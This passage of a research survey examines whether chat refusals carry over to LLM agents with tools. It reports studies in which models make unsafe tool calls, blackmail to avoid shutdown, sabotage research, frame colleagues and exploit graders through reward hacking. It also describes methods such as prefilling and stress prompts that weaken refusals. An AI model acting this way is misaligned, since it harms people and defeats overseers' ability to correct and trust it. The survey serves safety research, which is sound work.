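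| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, refused in chat | Unsafe call, not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

All five models made fewer unsafe calls on requests they had refused in chat, so refusals carried over to some extent. Llama made unsafe calls about half as often on these requests. For Qwen, a refusal in chat only weakly predicted what the model would do with tools. Part of the difference may come from the system prompts, some of which included safety reminders in both settings.

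Command R's low rate seems to come from using tools less overall rather than from judging well when to use them. The model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, and it used tools for just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Extra pressure in the prompt raised $D$ to 66% for Qwen but made much less difference to the other models. A safety reminder lowered $D$ for all five models, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

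These models have 7 to 70 billion parameters, date from 2024 and 2025, and acted without reasoning first. The prompts with tools are also worded differently from the chat prompts, because they name the tools. An instruction to use the record tool may sound more routine than a general request for someone's private data, so $D$ measures the effect of the tools and the wording together.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares how two older models behave with and without tools, using identical prompts. The models had to make bank transfers under a $1,000 limit and a rule against splitting larger sums. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never suggested breaking the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 63% of ordinary cases and in 85% of cases where the prompt presented the transfer as an internal adjustment.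 Mistral 7B kept to the rules in ordinary cases but broke them in 76% of the internal adjustments. A gap between what a model says and does can therefore appear even when the wording is the same. However, the requests were everyday errands, so the experiment tests whether a model obeys a rule, not whether it refuses to do harm.

More recent commercial models sometimes refuse in writing but make a forbidden tool call in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly with prompts designed to get around refusals. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, they did this in 219 of about 4,500 runs. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of the runs that GPT-5.2 ended with a refusal also included a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude.

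This resembles the knowing-doing gap, but some of these cases may be less contradictory than they seem. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text written after the tools had returned their data, so a model that opened a file, saw what was in it and declined to pass it on would count as both acting and refusing. Claude's better results also came largely from not using tools, since it made no calls in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

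### The refusal direction

To find out why refusals fail to carry over, Gupta and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in each model's internal vectors. This is the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless chat prompts at the last token before the reply, scaled to length 1:

$$\hat r=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert},\qquad s(x)=\hat r^{\top}x.$$

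The score $s(x)$ measures how strongly a new vector $x$ points in this direction. The method comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a single such direction controls refusal in chat models.

For harmful requests, the average score was significantly lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models (all but Llama). In all five, a low score predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

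If a weak refusal signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. The researchers raised the signal in each run with tools to its value for the matching chat prompt and changed nothing else. This prevented 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen's and 34% of Command R's. It prevented 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made few. In most cases where an unsafe call was prevented, the model made no call instead of a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

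Pushing the vectors further in the same direction had a similar drawback. In Qwen, it cut the rate of unsafe calls from 54% to 24%, but tool use on harmless requests fell from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, a push strong enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls also stopped 87% to 90% of the harmless ones. The direction seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how carefully it acts.

Restoring the signal may have helped so little for several reasons. The researchers changed one direction in one layer, and refusal may depend on others. The direction may also represent something other than refusal, since they derived it from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Removing it made three models refuse less in chat, as expected, but raised Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to 94% and made Gemma refuse more. As with probes, the score may predict behaviour without causing it,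 for instance if both depend on how innocent a request looks to the model.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, traced the weaker signal to one part of the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but only 3% of the same requests when acting as an agent. The agent prompt added a role, instructions for using tools, and tool definitions in a structured format with nested fields. The researchers added these parts one at a time and measured how well the chat refusal direction still separated harmful from harmless requests.

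| Prompt | AUC for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.93 |
| Plain chat, as long as the agent prompt | 0.92 |
| With role and tool instructions | 0.89 |
| With tool definitions as well | 0.74 |
| Same definitions rewritten as ordinary text | 0.89 |
| Original format, with nonsense words in the definitions | 0.78 |

The format of the tool definitions mattered more than their content. Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate this format with taking action. When they subtracted the format's average effect from Llama's vectors, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, though a stronger correction made most of the output unusable.

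They also tested a remedy that does not change the model's vectors. The model first judges the request with the tools described in ordinary text, and receives the structured definitions only if it considers the request safe. Across four models, two of them commercial, the average refusal rate rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. When the model made the same check with the structured definitions, the rate reached 45%, so the improvement did not come only from asking the model to think about safety first.

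### Training on written refusals

Comparing chat with tool use in a finished model shows only how large the gap between them is. Finding out what chat training contributed requires training a model on chat alone and checking whether its actions change. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) did this with seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each harmful request came with the address of a relevant web page, and the model had to decide whether to fetch it. For comparison, the model also received a harmless request to summarise the same page.

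Before training, the models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests and an average of about 62% of the harmful ones, so they took some account of a request's purpose. However, about a third of the calls they made for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with plain refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers, all without tool calls. When three of the models were tested on different harmful requests, the share that led to a call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points. These models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of the harmless requests. Training on written refusals can therefore make a model less likely to act on harmful requests.

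The other four models gave no clear result. Two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one made noticeably fewer harmless calls, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with the same settings, so these failures may be due more to the settings than to the models.

The size of the effect may depend on whether a model already uses the same internal signal for refusing and for calling tools. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers strengthened a text-refusal direction in each model. This reduced harmful calls by 71 points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes 3 and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but increased them in Qwen2.5. The first three are the models in which training later carried over cleanly, and its effects ranked in the same order. These results suggest that this test could predict where refusal training will help, but three cases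 are too few to establish a rule.

Fetching a page is also a mild action, and a model that avoids it is not necessarily safe. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from memory for another 60%.

### Ethical advice that changed an agent's actions

Anthropic ran a larger set of experiments on its own models after tests in 2025 showed that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, an AI agent reads in company emails that engineers plan to shut it down, and also finds information it could use for blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Claude 4 models chose blackmail and how training could prevent it.

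The researchers considered three explanations for this behaviour. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining, such as science fiction about dangerous AI. They now favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training was chat without tools, which had been enough for models that people used mainly for conversation. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the character that chat training had created.

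Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured its average rate of misaligned actions in three kinds of scenario, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Agent scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Agent scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
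| Agent scenarios with reasons, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Chat advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| Chat advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

The first set contained about 10,000 scenarios much like those in the test, and the assistant behaved well in every one, but training on it only lowered the rate from 22% to 15%. For the second set, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as being open about its uncertainty and respecting rules and human decisions, then removed these instructions before training. The model behaved equally well in both sets, but in the second it more often explained which values were at stake.

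The chat data was very different from the test. A user describes a dilemma, such as one where breaking a rule would help achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant has no tools and does not face the dilemma itself. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of agent scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better overall in a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass these three tests.

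Kutasov and colleagues obtained a smaller gain by changing the prompts for RL. The original prompts were mostly harmful requests in plain chat. The researchers kept the users' messages but added definitions of tools that were useless for the request, and longer, more varied system prompts. Claude then improved faster on the agent scenarios. The researchers call the effect small but significant, though the tool definitions may not be the only cause, because the system prompts changed too. Still, the result fits those of Pan and colleagues. If structured tool definitions weaken refusal because a model has only seen them when it was supposed to act, then practising refusal with the definitions present should help.

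### Why advice carried over when many refusals did not

The success with Claude can be consistent with the unsafe calls in Gupta and colleagues' test because the two experiments make different comparisons. Gupta and colleagues compared the same model in chat and with tools, while the Claude experiment compared a model's actions before and after extra training. Chat training could greatly reduce harmful actions and still leave more of them with tools than in chat. Nawal and colleagues' experiment is a fairer comparison for Claude because it also measured actions before and after training. It found that even plain refusals carried over to actions in some models.

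The content of the training data probably explains much of the remaining difference. A refusal in chat is often just a few standard opening words, which a model never writes if it starts its reply with a tool call. Good advice explains why a goal doesn't justify certain means, and that reasoning applies equally to a conversation and to an agent with access to email. The last row of the table supports this explanation. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. Without this rewrite, training on chat advice reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 19%, so most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers.

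Reasons learned in chat can also help only if the model has a chance to use them. In one of Anthropic's examples, the trained Claude writes out five options, rejects blackmail as manipulative and accepts the shutdown. The models in *Behavior Beyond Text* ran with reasoning switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 is also a stronger model than most of those in the open experiments, and its test involved temptations during a job instead of harmful requests from a user. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one copy of a model on bare refusals and another on refusals with reasons, then give both the same tools and the same harmful requests.

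### How agent training affects refusals

Fine-tuning on agent tasks can weaken refusals even when every training task is harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train models on ordinary examples of web browsing or programming, then gave them harmful tasks of the same kind.

| Model and type of task | Harmful tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks refused, before → after |
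|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

All five models completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Some of this increase reflects greater skill, because a model has to be able to operate a website before it can do harm with it. Refusal rates are better evidence of a change in willingness. They fell in six of the eight comparisons but rose for two models on the web tasks. The web percentages correspond to a test of 63 tasks, so GLM refused one more task after fine-tuning and Qwen refused six more.

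The fine-tuned Llama model could still refuse. Before fine-tuning, all its refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Fine-tuning made the model much less likely to open this way and more likely to start on the task. When the researchers began each reply with "I can't", the fine-tuned model refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%.

Yang, Padarha and colleagues found a subtler effect of RL in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025). They used PPO and GRPO to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models to answer factual questions with a search engine. In ordinary use, the trained models' refusal scores stayed within a point of the original instruct models' scores. The trained models typically turned a harmful request into a harmless search, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime.

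In a stress test designed to interfere with refusal, the RL-trained models scored up to about 69% lower than the instruct models on a scale of how harmless their searches were. They also tended to go on to further harmful searches where the instruct models stopped. A plausible reason is that the reward favours searches that closely match the question, since these usually find the answer, and training on harmless questions never penalises this habit. The researchers found that RL had gradually moved the model's vectors along a direction that already separated harmful from harmless searches in the instruct model. When they added a penalty for moving that way, safety returned to its original level and accuracy did not fall.

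These two studies suggest that agent training leaves refusal in place but makes it easier to bypass. RL may do less damage than SFT in ordinary use, although the studies used different tasks and models. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that RL with checkable rewards can preserve a model's safeguards. Neither agent study tested the models in chat without tools, so their results don't show whether someone who only talked to these models would notice a change.

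### Whether learning to exploit graders spreads

Agent training can also teach misconduct directly. If the program that scores a task has a flaw, RL reinforces any behaviour that exploits it, such as making a test pass without solving the problem. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that had learned reward hacking in coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for instance by sabotaging safety research.

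Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. Four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters learned to exploit the graders in most runs after the prompt described the graders' flaws and asked the models not to use them. The wider misconduct was inconsistent. Its average rate across all the tests was only 4% to 6% in the four most misaligned of these runs, and the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed.

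Testing with chat questions alone would have missed most of the misalignment in another version of the experiment, in which two Olmo 3 models learned about the flaws from synthetic documents before RL. After RL, they gave misaligned answers to 2% to 4% of general chat questions, but framed a colleague for misconduct in 15% to 65% of runs of an agent scenario. Some of this misalignment may have been present without the exploits, because the smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misconduct when it trained with the flaws removed.

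In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to reward hack led to almost no broader misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in a varied set of coding environments and let the models discover the flaws themselves. Both models learned to exploit graders and also did so more often in new environments, though they frequently gave up after one attempt. When asked in chat about their goals and character, they showed no sign of broader misalignment. They also scored close to zero for misalignment on MacDiarmid and colleagues' agent tests, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

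Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, without changing in character. The researchers tried to provoke a wider change by condemning exploits in the prompt as a sign of a dangerous model while RL continued to reward them. The models went on exploiting the graders and behaved no worse elsewhere. Both models can undergo a wider change, since they became broadly misaligned after SFT in a replication of earlier work. The RL training may have been too short or too focused on software to have the same effect.

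The most recent of these experiments did find that cheating clearly spread to other misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions failed, and described possible exploits in the prompt. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to blackmail and to frame a colleague. This did not happen in runs where it never learned to cheat. When the training prompt instead called the exploits acceptable, the model cheated just as much but behaved about as well elsewhere as a model that had never cheated. The spread apparently depended more on whether cheating meant breaking the rules than on the cheating itself.

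The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement. GPT-OSS-120B showed little or no spread in both experiments that used it, whereas Olmo and Llama were more susceptible. How the models learned about the flaws may also matter. A model that reads a description of cheating and then cheats may associate its behaviour with everything it has read about cheaters, while a model that finds a flaw by chance may learn only that a certain command works. If so, though, the condemning prompts in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment should have caused some spread, unless they came too late in training to change what the model associated with the exploits.

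Jose and Stastny also tried to change that meaning before RL by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe the practice favourably and defended this view in debate, but this did not prevent misalignment once it learned to cheat. It was then more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

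Documents had worked much better for Claude. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later RL. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. In a control experiment, they trained the model on documents that linked reward hacking to ethical positions it had not previously associated with cheating. Models that then learned to cheat adopted those positions.
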